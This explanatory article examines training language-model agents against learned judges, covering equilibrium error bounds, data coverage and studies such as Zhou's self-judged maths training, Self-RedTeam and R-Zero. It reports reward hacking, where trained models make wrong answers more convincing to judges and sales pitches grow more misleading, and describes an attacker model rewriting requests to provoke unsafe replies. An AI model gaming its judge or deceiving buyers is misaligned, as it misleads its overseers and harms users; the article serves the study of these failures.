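Luo and colleagues also calculate that if a correct verdict earns 1 point and a wrong rejection loses 1, a wrong acceptance has to lose more than 12 points before rejecting scores better. The threshold would rise to 37 points if the agents' work were correct 95% of the time. As agents get better at their tasks, this kind of reward increasingly favours skipping the check.

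### What a small error guarantees

If the judge's errors are small enough, there is a limit to what an agent can gain by abandoning an equilibrium. Let uᵢ(π) be agent i's true expected return when the agents follow the joint policy π, and let vᵢ(π) be its expected return according to the judge. Suppose the two differ by at most e for every joint policy in the comparison. Let π* be a Nash equilibrium under the judge, and let π′ be the same joint policy except that agent i has switched to another policy. Then:

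uᵢ(π′) ≤ vᵢ(π′) + e ≤ vᵢ(π*) + e ≤ uᵢ(π*) + 2e

The first and last steps use the limit on the judge's error. The middle step holds because π* is an equilibrium under the judge, so agent i can't raise its judged return if it is the only one to switch. Its true return can therefore rise by at most 2e. *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues, 2019) proves this for games whose payoffs researchers estimate by simulation. Training rarely reaches an exact equilibrium, but *Exploiting Extensive-Form Structure in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2023) gives a version for approximate ones. If an agent could still gain up to γ under the judge by switching, its true return could rise by at most 2e + γ.

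An agent can gain the full 2e. Suppose its current policy is worth 5 points and an alternative is worth 7, but the judge scores both at 6. The error is 1 point in each case, and the agent has no reason to switch even though it would gain 2 points. A judge that adds 10 points to every policy's score has a large error but leaves the equilibria unchanged, so developers should remove any constant offset before they estimate e.

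The guarantee covers only what one agent could gain by switching alone. In the stag hunt, if both players hunt hare, neither can do better by switching alone, so they could keep hunting hare even with a perfect judge.

The number of agents doesn't appear in the limit, but it can affect e, which depends on the policies as well as the judge. Suppose a judge overrates misleading conversations by 5 points and scores all others correctly. If 1% of the early conversations are misleading, its average error is 0.05, and a developer might conclude that no agent has more than 0.1 points to gain. If the agents later mislead in half of their conversations, the average error is 2.5 and the limit rises to 5, even though the judge hasn't changed. The early figure wasn't a valid value for e because it didn't cover the policies the agents later learned.

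Error measurements can also fail to carry over to other data when no agent has adapted to the judge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), developers adjusted a prompted judge on 15 code directories until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time. With the same prompt, it agreed only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 code repositories.

The proof needs the judge to be accurate only at the equilibrium and at joint policies in which a single agent departs from it. If five agents have ten possible policies each, there are 100,000 joint policies, but the proof uses the judge's error at only 46 of them, the equilibrium and nine alternatives for each agent. Theorists say that data covering an equilibrium and all such departures have unilateral coverage.

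Because π* is an equilibrium under the judge, developers don't know which 46 joint policies matter until training has found π*. In the flattery example, the judge scores the agents correctly when both are honest or only one flatters. Data on those cases would reveal no error, yet the agents could still settle on mutual flattery, which the judge overrates by 4 points.

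## What training runs with learned judges have shown

Several research groups have trained language models on a learned judge's scores while a second role, such as an opponent or a question-writer, was also learning. Their results and those of a single-agent study show that training can make a judge's errors more common and harder for other judges to catch. It is less clear how much worse the problem gets when co-players are also learning, because none of the groups varied the co-players and the judge independently.

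### More convincing wrong answers

The clearest measurements come from *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), in which Zhou trained Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 models on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. In each round, a model wrote four answers to each of 128 problems and judged them itself without seeing the correct solutions. The training program paired accepted answers with rejected ones and made the accepted ones more likely through direct preference optimisation, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. Zhou calls this self-play, but each episode has only one agent.

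To audit the judge, Zhou had a program compare every answer with the correct final answer, a "hidden anchor" that neither the judge nor the training algorithm could use. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model was right 20.9% of the time, but the judge passed 71.6% of its answers. In every 1,000 answers, the judge passed about 201 of the 209 correct ones and 515 of the 791 wrong ones. After training, the pass rate was 93.8% and accuracy was 20.2%, averaged over three runs. The judge had already been passing 96% of correct answers, so nearly all of the increase in its pass rate came from wrong ones.

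The judge's reward caused this. In a control run, Zhou instead rewarded answers for matching the anchor. Accuracy rose by 3 percentage points, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy barely changed.

Because the same model wrote and graded the answers, training might have changed its grading as well as its answers. Zhou tested this by having a frozen copy of the original model grade answers from before and after training. On a subset of 128 problems, the frozen copy accepted 65% of the earlier wrong answers and 89% of the later ones, so the wrong answers themselves had become more convincing.

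Judges from other developers helped little. Zhou assembled a panel from Qwen, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma that passed an answer only if all three models accepted it. The panel passed 44% of wrong answers before training. After training, it passed 55% in the most favourable of three runs and 65% on average. When Zhou used the panel's verdict as the training reward, the policy learned to satisfy all three judges at once, and the panel passed 73% of wrong answers. A larger Qwen judge not used in training also accepted more wrong answers, 85% instead of 56%.

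Zhou argues that all these judges respond to how plausible an answer looks, so an answer that looks right to one tends to look right to the others. The remedy is to make the judge work out its own answer before it uses the one it is grading. The 4-billion-parameter judge can solve 93% of these problems, yet it accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when told to recompute the solution and check. When it had to write down its own answer first and accept only a match, it accepted 1.2%. A judge that answers independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so the share of wrong answers it accepts can't exceed the share of problems it gets wrong.

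In training, Zhou had the judge solve each problem without seeing the policy's answer, and rewarded the policy if the two answers matched. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The new reward prevented the inflation, but the model's accuracy at maths stayed flat.

Zhou got these results in a deliberately difficult setting, suppressing the model's reasoning to keep accuracy low. The gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so low accuracy leaves room for a larger gap. With reasoning on, the model was right 84% of the time before training, and the gap afterwards was under 9 points. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma model, the pass rate rose significantly in only three of five runs.

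Having the judge commit to its own solution first also requires a judge that can do the task. On programming problems, Zhou had a 1.7-billion-parameter model choose among 16 of its own programs, and the pass rate based on its judgments was 59 points above the true rate. When the model committed to its own solution first, the gap grew to 64 points, because most of its solutions were wrong. The method is also harder to apply to negotiations, which usually have no single correct outcome for a judge to write down in advance.

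### Checking the judge against people

When a task has no answer key, researchers can compare the judge's ratings with those of human raters. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) did this in *SOTOPIA-π* for agents that act out social situations, such as haggling over a price or persuading a friend to join a trip. They started with Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, and trained it to imitate conversations between two copies of GPT-4. They then had two copies of the trained agent talk to each other, and trained it further on the conversations in which GPT-4 rated it highly for achieving its goal.

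The researchers tested the result on 14 hard tasks with GPT-3.5 as a fixed partner. GPT-4 and people both rated goal completion out of 10.

| Agent | GPT-4's rating | People's rating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Mistral-7B | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 |
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 |

GPT-4 rated the small model almost as highly as GPT-4, but human raters put it nearly a full point behind. The gap between GPT-4's ratings and the human ratings also widened during training, as one would expect if selecting conversations by score also selects the judge's errors. A bias towards GPT-4's own style probably doesn't fully explain the gap, because it was smaller for GPT-4's conversations than for the small model's.

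People still rated the trained agent above the original Mistral-7B, including by about 2 points on believability. The judge had overstated a real improvement, so this wasn't overoptimisation. The experiment can't show the effect of a co-player that is also learning, because both copies in the practice conversations had the same policy, the agent learned from those conversations in a single batch, and its partner in the tests never changed.

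In a later experiment, people agreed with the judge, but the training still had harmful effects. El and Zou used GPT-4o mini to play 20 customers, who chose between two sales pitches for the same product. One model wrote both pitches, and the researchers then fine-tuned it on the winners. In one version of the training, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. When Llama 3.1 8B was trained this way, the simulated customers preferred its new pitches to its old ones 55.9% of the time. Human participants chose the new pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%.

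The simulated audience thus predicted well which pitches would persuade people. But the share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. One pitch for a watch case claimed that it was silicone, which the product description didn't mention. Newer labels of the same kind wouldn't have solved the problem, because even a judge that predicted buyers' choices perfectly would have rewarded the same pitches. The judge would have needed information about whether the claims were true.

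The increase was small, and the abstract makes the trade-off look clearer than it was. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deception, but the tables show that these figures come from two different training methods. On social media, disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts for a Qwen model but fell from 7.8% to 5.5% for a Llama model. There was also no adapting rival, because one untrained model wrote both competing messages.

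### An attacker and a defender under a fixed classifier

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-RedTeam, a system in which the attacker and defender both adapt. One language model plays both roles. As the attacker, it rewrites requests to provoke an unsafe response, and as the defender, it answers them. WildGuard, a safety classifier that stays fixed throughout, labels whether the request is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the defender refused. The attacker wins if it gets a harmful response or makes the defender refuse a harmless request.

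The researchers also trained an attacker against a defender that didn't learn. This attacker used a single tactic in 86% of its attempts. When the defender learned too, no tactic made up more than 30% of attempts, and the attacks were 17.8% more diverse by a measure of similarity in meaning. A learning opponent can therefore prevent one kind of narrow exploitation, because a tactic stops earning reward once the defender can handle it.

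The same comparison gives a rare hint of how a learning co-player changes what a judge has to score. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a model. Under the original model, it was 24.7 for the attacks from self-play and 8.6 for those from the attacker with a frozen opponent. In log terms, each token of the self-play attacks was about 1.05 nats more surprising on average. Part of this difference may reflect variety, since varied text is harder to predict even when it hasn't drifted. The perplexities also measure how unusual the attacks were for the original model, while WildGuard's errors would depend on how much the attacks differed from its own training data. Liu and colleagues report diversity and safety for both kinds of attacker, but the comparison doesn't include WildGuard's error rate on their attacks.

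Self-play made the defenders safer. The largest reported reduction in successful attacks was 95%, with Llama 3.1 8B's harmful responses to plain requests falling from 6.3% to 0.3%. Each of four ordinary models improved by between 33% and 45% on average. Stronger attacks still often worked. Against a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the success rate for one set of disguised requests fell from 86% to 49%, and the rate for an automated multi-turn attack fell only from 88% to 80%.

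In a separate run, the researchers replaced WildGuard with Qwen3Guard, a newer classifier. The resulting model did better on 8 of 11 safety measures, with an average relative gain of 4%. One measure was unchanged, and the two that got worse both track whether the model still answers harmless requests. Qwen3Guard supplied the reward from the start, so this is evidence for choosing a better judge but doesn't test whether updating the judge during training helps.

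Liu and colleagues argue that the gains are real because judges not used in training also recorded fewer successful attacks. This is useful evidence, but a separate judge is a weaker check if it tends to make the same mistakes as the training judge. Zhou found that wrong answers optimised against one judge also passed judges from other developers.

The paper also proves that if the attacker and defender reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender responds safely to every prompt. The proof assumes that a plain refusal scores 0 and that the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. At equilibrium, the defender must average at least 0, since otherwise it could do better by always refusing. If any prompt led to a negative score, the attacker could gain by using only that prompt, which would push the average below 0, so the policies wouldn't have been at equilibrium.

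"Safe" in this proof means only that the judge's score is at least 0. If the judge gives a harmful response a positive score, the defender can produce that response at equilibrium and the theorem still holds. In practice, training adds other rewards and is unlikely to reach an exact equilibrium.

### When the source of the reward changes too

In Self-RedTeam the reward model stays the same while the agents learn. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) takes the reward from one of the learners. It trains two copies of a language model in turn, a challenger that writes maths questions and a solver that answers them. No one supplies correct answers, so the solver attempts each question ten times and its most common answer becomes the label. The solver then earns a reward for answers that match the label.

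The challenger's main reward depends on how far the solver disagrees with itself. If a share p of the attempts match the most common answer, the reward is

r = 1 − 2 × |p − ½|

It is highest, at 1, when half of the attempts match, and falls to 0.2 when 90% do. This is meant to keep questions at the edge of the solver's ability.

With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the solver's average score on maths tests rose from 42.6 to 49.1 over the first three rounds, then fell to 46.5 in the fourth. Smaller models declined sooner. The labels were becoming less accurate well before the larger model's scores fell. According to VentureBeat, the researchers used a stronger language model as the reference and found that label accuracy had dropped from 79% in the first round to 63% by the third.

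The current solver labels every new question by vote, so the judge is as recent as possible. The labels still get worse because the challenger learns to generate questions that the solver can't answer reliably, and the vote adds no information from outside the pair.

Some of the questions had no valid answer. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to check 200 of R-Zero's questions from each round. The share it judged valid fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. The challenger's reward is a plausible cause of the decline. A question with a missing condition or a contradiction can make the solver's answers disagree, and the reward formula treats that disagreement as a sign of useful difficulty.

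R-Zero filters its questions, keeping one for training only if between three and seven of the ten attempts agree with the vote. Huang and colleagues expected this to remove ambiguous questions, because very few attempts would agree on them. But only 27.6% of the questions that passed the filter in the fifth round were valid, an even smaller share than before filtering.

To test whether the invalid questions did harm, Li and colleagues trained the same model on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions. Both versions contained the same 766 valid questions. The other 507 were invalid in one version, while in the other GPT-5.6 Sol had repaired them, changing their difficulty as little as possible. The final maths scores were 46.5 with the invalid questions and 49.9 with the repaired ones.

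After ten rounds, R-Zero scored 11.6 points below the untrained model, while a revised system scored 5.8 points above it. The revised system's solver first learned to recognise invalid questions from examples labelled by GPT-5.6 Sol, and a second check discouraged the challenger from repeating itself. Those labels provided outside information about the mistakes that the voting couldn't detect.

Of these studies, R-Zero is closest to the earlier example of a seller steering a buyer into conversations that the judge scores inaccurately. Huang and colleagues also trained a solver on questions from a challenger that had not learned, and it scored 45.0, against 49.9 with the trained challenger. At least early on, the solver gained more from a better question-writer than it lost from the bad labels, so the study doesn't show that a learning co-player is harmful overall.

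In *Multi-Agent Evolve*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) added a judge to the proposer and solver roles. A single network with 3 billion parameters proposes questions, solves them and grades both the questions and the answers. The proposer gets more reward when the solver scores badly and when the judge rates the question as clear and solvable, which should discourage impossible questions. Questions with a low quality score don't enter the training set.

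The system trains all three roles, but it rewards the judge only for writing its score in the right format. The judge can therefore change throughout training without any direct pressure to become more accurate. The best version of the system raised the average score on 22 benchmarks from 55.3 to 59.9. The average reached 57.2 when the judge was not trained, and 56.2 when the quality filter was removed.

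When Chen and colleagues switched off the judge's training, updates from the other two roles still changed the judge, because all three roles share one set of weights. The 57.2 is therefore not the result for a frozen judge. Similarly, when they switched off the solver's training, the average still rose to 57.8, because the solver's answers came from a network that was learning to propose and judge. These comparisons measure the value of each role's training signal, but benchmark scores can't show whether the judge's grading became more or less accurate.

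### Separating co-players from the judge

To isolate the effect of learning co-players, researchers would need to train the same agent under four conditions. Its co-player would either learn or stay frozen at its starting policy. The judge would either stay as first fitted or receive regular updates from labels on current play. The task would also need a hidden true score, such as the payoffs in a bargaining game, so that the researchers could measure how far the judge overstates quality. Suppose the results, in points of overstatement, were as follows (the numbers are invented):

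| | Judge frozen | Judge refreshed |
|---|---|---|
| Co-player frozen | 10 | 4 |
| Co-player learning | 25 | 7 |

A learning co-player adds 15 points of error when the judge is frozen but only 3 when it is kept up to date, so refreshing the judge would remove 12 of the 15 points. If the co-player added 15 points in both cases, an outdated judge wouldn't explain the added error, and developers would have to look for another cause, such as competition for errors that the new labels also contain.

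Comparing a run with one learner to a run with two is fair only if the amount of optimisation is equal. After the same number of updates, two learners will usually have moved their joint behaviour further than one, so a larger error might reflect only the greater total movement. One solution is to compare the runs at two points. The first is when the main agent's policy has moved equally far in both runs, measured in nats of KL divergence, which gives the full effect of adding a second learner. The second is when the joint divergence is equal, which shows whether a nat of movement by the co-player increases the error more than a nat by the main agent.

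The frozen judge also needs as many labels as the refreshed one, all from early play. Otherwise the refreshed judge might do better only because it had more data. A useful fifth condition would replace the learning co-player with a sequence of checkpoints saved from another run. That co-player would change without responding to the agent, so the researchers could tell whether the harm comes from change alone or from two agents adapting to each other.

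Each condition would need many runs, because with only a few, researchers could easily mistake chance for an effect of the co-player. In Zhou's Gemma experiment, the judge's pass rate became inflated in three runs out of five. If the true chance of inflation were 60% in every condition, a set of five runs would still show it in every run about 8% of the time, and in at most one run about 9% of the time.

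None of these studies ran all four conditions. Liu and colleagues compared frozen and learning opponents under a frozen judge, which covers one column of the table, but they measured attack diversity and safety. Ibarz and colleagues compared a frozen judge with a refreshed one in Atari games with no learning co-player. The two sets of results can't be combined into an answer because the studies used different tasks and measured different outcomes.

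## Choosing the first judge and the behaviour it must be trained on

Before training begins, developers have to decide whose play to collect and label. Expert play shows what the agents should learn, and self-play is easier to collect because one policy supplies both sides. Data on good behaviour can be enough for a single agent, but when there are several, developers can't use a judge fitted only to good play to tell whether one of them would gain by doing something else.

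### Measuring what the data cover

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ask what a fixed set of comparisons must contain before a learner can find a Nash equilibrium from it. Each comparison shows two episodes and has one label per agent, marking the episode that was better for that agent. The theory assumes that an agent's reward is a weighted sum of known features of play. In simplified form, the uncertainty about a piece of play with features x is

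uncertainty(x) = √(xᵀ M⁻¹ x), where M = λI + Σ d dᵀ

The sum runs over all comparisons, and d is the difference between the two episodes' features. I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small positive constant that keeps M invertible.

Suppose conversations have two features, the number of misleading statements by the seller and the number of challenges by the buyer. In each of 99 comparisons, the two conversations differ by one misleading statement and have the same number of challenges. With λ = 1, the uncertainty about a misleading statement is 1/√100 = 0.1. The uncertainty about a challenge is 1, and more comparisons of this kind would not reduce it.

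Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so x must be measured relative to a reference episode. Zhang and colleagues use raw features instead, so some uncertainty can remain however many comparisons people make. They also add a similar term for how the environment responds to actions, which matters when agents learn from stored data without playing.

A joint policy's uncertainty is the total uncertainty over an episode, averaged over the episodes the policy produces. The three kinds of coverage require low uncertainty for different sets of joint policies. The last column shows how many joint policies are in each set for the earlier example of five agents with ten policies each.

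| Coverage | Joint policies that need low uncertainty | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Single-policy | The equilibrium | 1 |
| Unilateral | The equilibrium and every case in which one agent alone departs from it | 46 |
| Uniform | Every joint policy | 100,000 |

### Why equilibrium play is not enough

A single agent can learn from data that cover only the best policy if it assumes the worst about anything unfamiliar, because it then has no reason to leave behaviour it knows to be good. In a game, this assumption isn't enough. The learner can't recognise an equilibrium without knowing what reward each agent would get by switching to another policy.

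Zhang and colleagues prove this with two small games. Each can be pictured as two sellers competing for one customer, each with an honest pitch and a misleading one. In one game the honest pitch always beats the misleading one, and in the other it always loses. The table gives the first seller's share of the sales.

| First seller | Second seller | Market that rewards honesty | Market that rewards misleading |
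|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Honest | Misleading | 1 | 0 |
| Misleading | Honest | 0 | 1 |
| Misleading | Misleading | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The equilibrium is for both sellers to be honest in one market and for both to mislead in the other. Suppose the data contain only contests between two honest sellers or two misleading ones. The data then include both equilibria, but the sellers split the sales equally every time, so the two markets look identical.

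No algorithm can do well in both markets with these data. If the sellers are honest with probabilities p and q, the amounts they could gain by switching add up to 1 − (p + q)/2 in the market that rewards honesty and (p + q)/2 in the other. The two totals sum to 1, so in at least one market the sellers could still gain half a point or more in total.

Self-play can easily produce data like this. If a policy is honest early in training and misleading later, each checkpoint plays against a copy that uses the same tactic, so the logs contain no contests between the two tactics. A developer could label thousands of these contests without learning which tactic beats the other.

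### Why one-agent departures are enough

If the data also include contests in which only one seller misleads, they cover the equilibrium and both departures from it in the market that rewards honesty. They can still leave out contests between two misleading sellers.

To find the equilibrium, Zhang and colleagues calculate the most that agents could gain in total by switching from each joint policy. Because the data leave the rewards uncertain, they use the highest plausible reward for switching and the lowest plausible reward for staying. They then choose the joint policy with the smallest total gain. If both sellers are honest, each earns 0.5 and would get 0 by misleading, so the possible gain is zero. If both mislead, each might be earning as little as 0 and could get 1 by switching to honesty. The total possible gain is then 2, so the algorithm correctly picks honesty for both.

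The same reasoning applies to larger games. The equilibrium has a small possible gain because the data cover it and every departure from it. The algorithm's choice has a possible gain no larger than the equilibrium's, and its true gain is no larger than its possible gain. The agents therefore end up close to an equilibrium, though perhaps not the one the developer had in mind.

The guarantee depends on the weighted-sum assumption, and the algorithm takes too much computation for real use. Developers still have to guess the equilibrium before training.

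### Four mixes of play

To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues trained teams using judges fitted to four mixes of play. They first trained expert agents on the true reward and kept earlier checkpoints as weaker agents. The mixes combined all-expert teams, expert teams with one weaker member, all-weak teams and teams that acted at random.

In Overcooked, two cooks in a small kitchen gather ingredients, cook them and serve the dishes. In Spread, a team must cover a set of landmarks without colliding. In Reference, each of two agents must reach a landmark that only its partner knows, so they have to communicate. The first four numeric columns give the proportion of each kind of play. Higher returns are better.

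| Mix | Expert | One weaker | All weak | Random | Overcooked | Reference | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most diverse | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 239 | −18.9 | −21.2 |
| No all-weak teams | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 222 | −18.8 | −21.0 |
| Expert and random | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 35 | −18.8 | −21.0 |
| Expert only | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | −29.0 | −21.0 |

Expert data alone was almost useless in Overcooked. Adding random play helped a little, but the results varied widely between runs. Replacing a third of the expert episodes with episodes that had one weaker cook helped much more. A second learning algorithm produced a similar pattern, with returns of 239, 215, 50 and 1 across the four mixes. A third algorithm barely learned the game, scoring 17 with the most diverse mix and 0 with the others.

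The mix of play the judge was trained on made almost no difference in Spread, the simplest game. In Reference, the judge needed some bad play to learn from, but random play was enough. But in a fourth game, Tag, where three predators have to move precisely to catch a faster prey, the share of expert play mattered more than variety.

Expert-only data probably fails because the episodes are too alike. If both teams do equally well, the label is nearly random. With mixed data, a judge may learn to reward the distinctive opening moves that expert teams often share, instead of the results.

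The Overcooked result is good evidence for including play with one weaker agent, but it doesn't isolate the effect of unilateral coverage. Teams with one weaker cook also supply episodes of middling quality, which may be what the judge lacked. Zhang and colleagues didn't include a mix that replaced these teams with all-weak ones, which would have separated the two explanations. Their weaker agents also covered only a small sample of the possible departures, whereas the theorem requires coverage of all of them.

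The experiment also did not test a judge under changing conditions. A program generated the preferences from the true returns, the data stayed fixed, and the prey in Tag did not learn. Training penalised actions that were rare in the data, so the returns reflect that penalty as well as the judge.

In Overcooked, the expert-only judge's step-by-step rewards were the closest to the true ones, yet it trained the worst team, so a developer relying on a standard error measure would have chosen the wrong data set. Zhang and colleagues point out that a judge could reward cooking a dish instead of serving it and still rank whole episodes almost correctly while rewarding the wrong steps. Developers who compare candidate data sets should therefore train a small team on each resulting judge if they have the resources.

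The method also worked less well with larger teams. In Spread with four agents, the mix that included teams with one weaker member scored −31.1 per agent, against −50.8 for random play. With seven agents it scored −25.5, slightly worse than random play at −23.6. The results don't show whether the judge or the learning algorithm caused the problem.

### A laxer condition for language models

Language models can produce far too many different answers for any data set to contain every departure. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, use a condition that takes account of how well the judge generalises. Two models answer the same prompt, and a judge predicts which answer people prefer. The condition compares the judge's possible error on the equilibrium policy's answers, paired with those of any opponent,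 with its error on the training data:

C = largest value of (average error against an opponent)² / (average squared error on the data)

The policy's shortfall against its strongest opponent is at most proportional to √(C/n), where n is the number of comparisons. Suppose the judge could be wrong by 25 percentage points against some opponent but by only 5 points on its data. C is then (25/5)² = 25, and the developer needs 25 times as many comparisons to get the same bound as if C were 1.

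Ye and colleagues say that C resembles unilateral coverage, because it fixes one side at the equilibrium and lets the other vary. C is less strict, because an opponent can be missing from the data without raising C much, as long as the judge's errors on that opponent stay small. Errors in opposite directions also cancel, because the formula averages them before squaring.

They doubt that even this condition holds in practice. They compared answers from a 7-billion-parameter and a 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma and found an average KL divergence of 456 nats. They conclude that C probably becomes enormous and that developers should collect new labels during training. Harmless changes of phrasing also increase the divergence, so it doesn't measure C. Even so, only labels on the new answers can show whether the judge is still accurate.

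### Allowing for wrong labels

Some labels will be wrong as well. In *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026) let an attacker alter a share ε of the comparisons in any way, and they calculate an upper limit on what agents could still gain by switching policies. The part of this limit that depends on ε grows almost in proportion to ε under uniform coverage, but with √ε under unilateral coverage. Cutting the share of altered comparisons from 4% to 1% reduces that part to about a quarter under uniform coverage, but only to half under unilateral coverage.

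This doesn't make uniform data safer in every case. The theorem for uniform coverage contains a factor that grows exponentially with episode length, so its limit could be the larger of the two for long episodes. Nika and colleagues also leave open whether a better algorithm could avoid the square root, and they consider uniform coverage rarely possible in practice.

Thin coverage is risky. An attacker who controls 1% of 10,000 comparisons can alter 100 of them, so if a departure appears in only 100 comparisons, the attacker can reverse every label used to train the judge on it. Careless raters do less harm because their mistakes fall on all kinds of episodes, but it still makes sense to have two people label the rarest departures.

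### Scores or pairwise preferences

Developers also have to choose between a scalar judge and a pairwise judge. A scalar judge gives each episode its own score, as the Bradley–Terry model does. A pairwise judge takes two episodes as input and predicts how likely people are to prefer one to the other.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) argues that an ideal pairwise judge does not depend on which policies produced its data. Its correct output for any pair is the share of people who prefer the first item, and that share is the same however often the pair appears in the data. A scalar judge summarises all of an item's comparisons in one number, so the mix of comparisons can affect that number.

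Suppose customers fall into three equal groups. One group ranks a detailed sales pitch first, a short one second and a flattering one third. Another prefers short, then flattering, then detailed, and the last prefers flattering, then detailed, then short. Each customer is consistent, but two thirds prefer detailed to short, two thirds prefer short to flattering, and two thirds prefer flattering to detailed. No set of scores can reproduce this circle. If the other two pairs are compared equally often, the best Bradley–Terry scores depend on the share of comparisons that are between the detailed and flattering pitches.

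| Share of comparisons that are detailed against flattering | Scalar judge's prediction that detailed wins | Ideal pairwise judge's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 50% | 33% |
| One tenth | 68% | 33% |
| None | 80% | No basis for one |

If co-players change so that detailed pitches compete against flattering ones more often, the old scalar judge will misjudge those contests, even though its training data included both kinds of pitch.

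The last row shows that the pairwise judge's advantage is limited, because it has to extrapolate from similar cases when there are no comparisons between two kinds of play. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that with limited data or an imperfect model, its accuracy still depends on the amount of data near each pair. The scalar judge's disadvantage also disappears if the Bradley–Terry formula describes people's preferences exactly, because the correct score differences are then the same for any mix that connects all the items.

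Both kinds of judge also need the whole episode as input. In the stag hunt, a pairwise judge given only "stag" and "hare" would become outdated when the partner changed, just as a scalar judge does.

Ye and colleagues compared the two forms by training judges from the same starting models on the same preference data. On reasoning questions, the pairwise judge's accuracy was 80.7% against the scalar judge's 74.2% with a small Gemma model, and 94.8% against 87.8% with Llama 3 8B. In the other three categories, the two were within 2 points of each other. The training data contained little maths or code, so the reasoning results suggest a pairwise judge may generalise better. However, the pairwise judge gave its verdict as text while the scalar judge used a newly added output layer, which could explain part of the gap.

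A pairwise judge needs 4,950 judgements to compare 100 episodes with one another, whereas a scalar judge needs only 100 scores. Developers can use fewer comparisons, but they then have to choose which episodes to compare each one against. Munos and colleagues paired the current policy's answers with answers from a blend of the current and starting policies. Because that blend changes during training, the reward for the same answer can change too, even if the judge is perfect.

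A pairwise judge is worth the extra cost if raters' preferences are likely to be cyclic (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A), as they may be when tactics counter one another. Otherwise, a scalar judge with better coverage is probably a better use of the same budget.

### A collection plan for nine pairings

Suppose a developer has buyers and sellers at three skill levels and expects the equilibrium to be an expert buyer paired with an expert seller. Unilateral coverage then requires five of the nine pairings, those that include at least one expert.

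| | Expert seller | Intermediate seller | Novice seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expert buyer** | Required (equilibrium) | Required | Required |
| **Intermediate buyer** | Required | Left out | Left out |
| **Novice buyer** | Required | Left out | Left out |

Self-play between equally skilled agents would supply only one of the five pairings that unilateral coverage includes, expert with expert. The other two pairings it would supply, intermediate with intermediate and novice with novice, are among the four that unilateral coverage leaves out.

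The developer should compare episodes from different pairings, because two conversations between the same expert buyer and novice seller reveal little about whether the seller would gain by playing like an expert. With 1,000 comparisons available, the developer could compare each of the four departures with expert play 200 times. Raters would label each comparison once for the buyer and once for the seller. The estimated preference rates would have standard errors of at most 3.5 percentage points.

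The remaining 200 comparisons could go to the four left-out pairings, 50 for each. The standard error for each pairing could be as high as 7 points, which is still small enough to reveal a large error in the judge's scores. These pairings can expose errors that occur only when both agents depart, such as the high score for mutual flattery.

The plan could also be built around the wrong equilibrium. If both agents settle on intermediate play, the required pairings are those in the middle row and middle column, and the original five include only two of them. Covering both possible equilibria takes eight of the nine pairings, which removes most of the saving.

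Skill levels also cover only some of the ways an agent can depart. These sellers might never mislead buyers by arranging true statements, so the developer should add one that does, perhaps by prompting a model to use the tactic or taking one from an opponent population. Unilateral coverage then also requires pairing the misleading seller with an expert buyer. It doesn't require pairing that seller with a novice buyer, but the tactic may do the most harm to novices, so some of the 200 spare comparisons should go to that pairing.

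## Limiting how far the agents move between judge updates

Agents that keep learning will start to behave in ways the judge's first training data doesn't cover, however carefully developers chose it. Until new labels arrive, developers can keep play close to that data by capping how far the agents move in total, training one agent at a time, shrinking each update, penalising unfamiliar actions or rewarding steady behaviour. All of these methods slow or restrict learning. Most of the evidence comes from games with a known score, so it shows how well the methods steady training but not how well they keep a learned judge's scores reliable.

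### One allowance for all the agents

A joint KL budget caps the KL divergence between current episodes and the episodes in the judge's training data. The agents' contributions add up to a single total, which the training program estimates from each new batch of episodes by comparing the current policies with those that produced the judge's data. When the total reaches the budget, all the agents stop learning until developers update the judge.

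Suppose the budget is 40 nats and the seller learns three times as fast as the buyer. The buyer's contribution grows by 1 nat per 1,000 updates and the seller's by 3.

| Rule | Updates before training stops | Buyer (nats) | Seller (nats) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared 40 nats, both stop when it runs out | 10,000 | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| 20 nats each, both stop when either runs out | 6,667 | 6.7 | 20 | 26.7 |
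| 20 nats each, each stops at its own limit | 20,000 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 20 nats each, seller slowed to the buyer's pace | 20,000 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

The shared allowance uses the whole budget fastest, but three quarters of it goes to the seller. Under the third rule, the buyer trains against a frozen seller for its last 13,333 updates and can learn to exploit it. Slowing the seller avoids both problems but takes twice as long as sharing. Under any of these rules, developers should keep measuring the total after an agent stops, because a frozen seller's contribution can still grow as the buyer changes.

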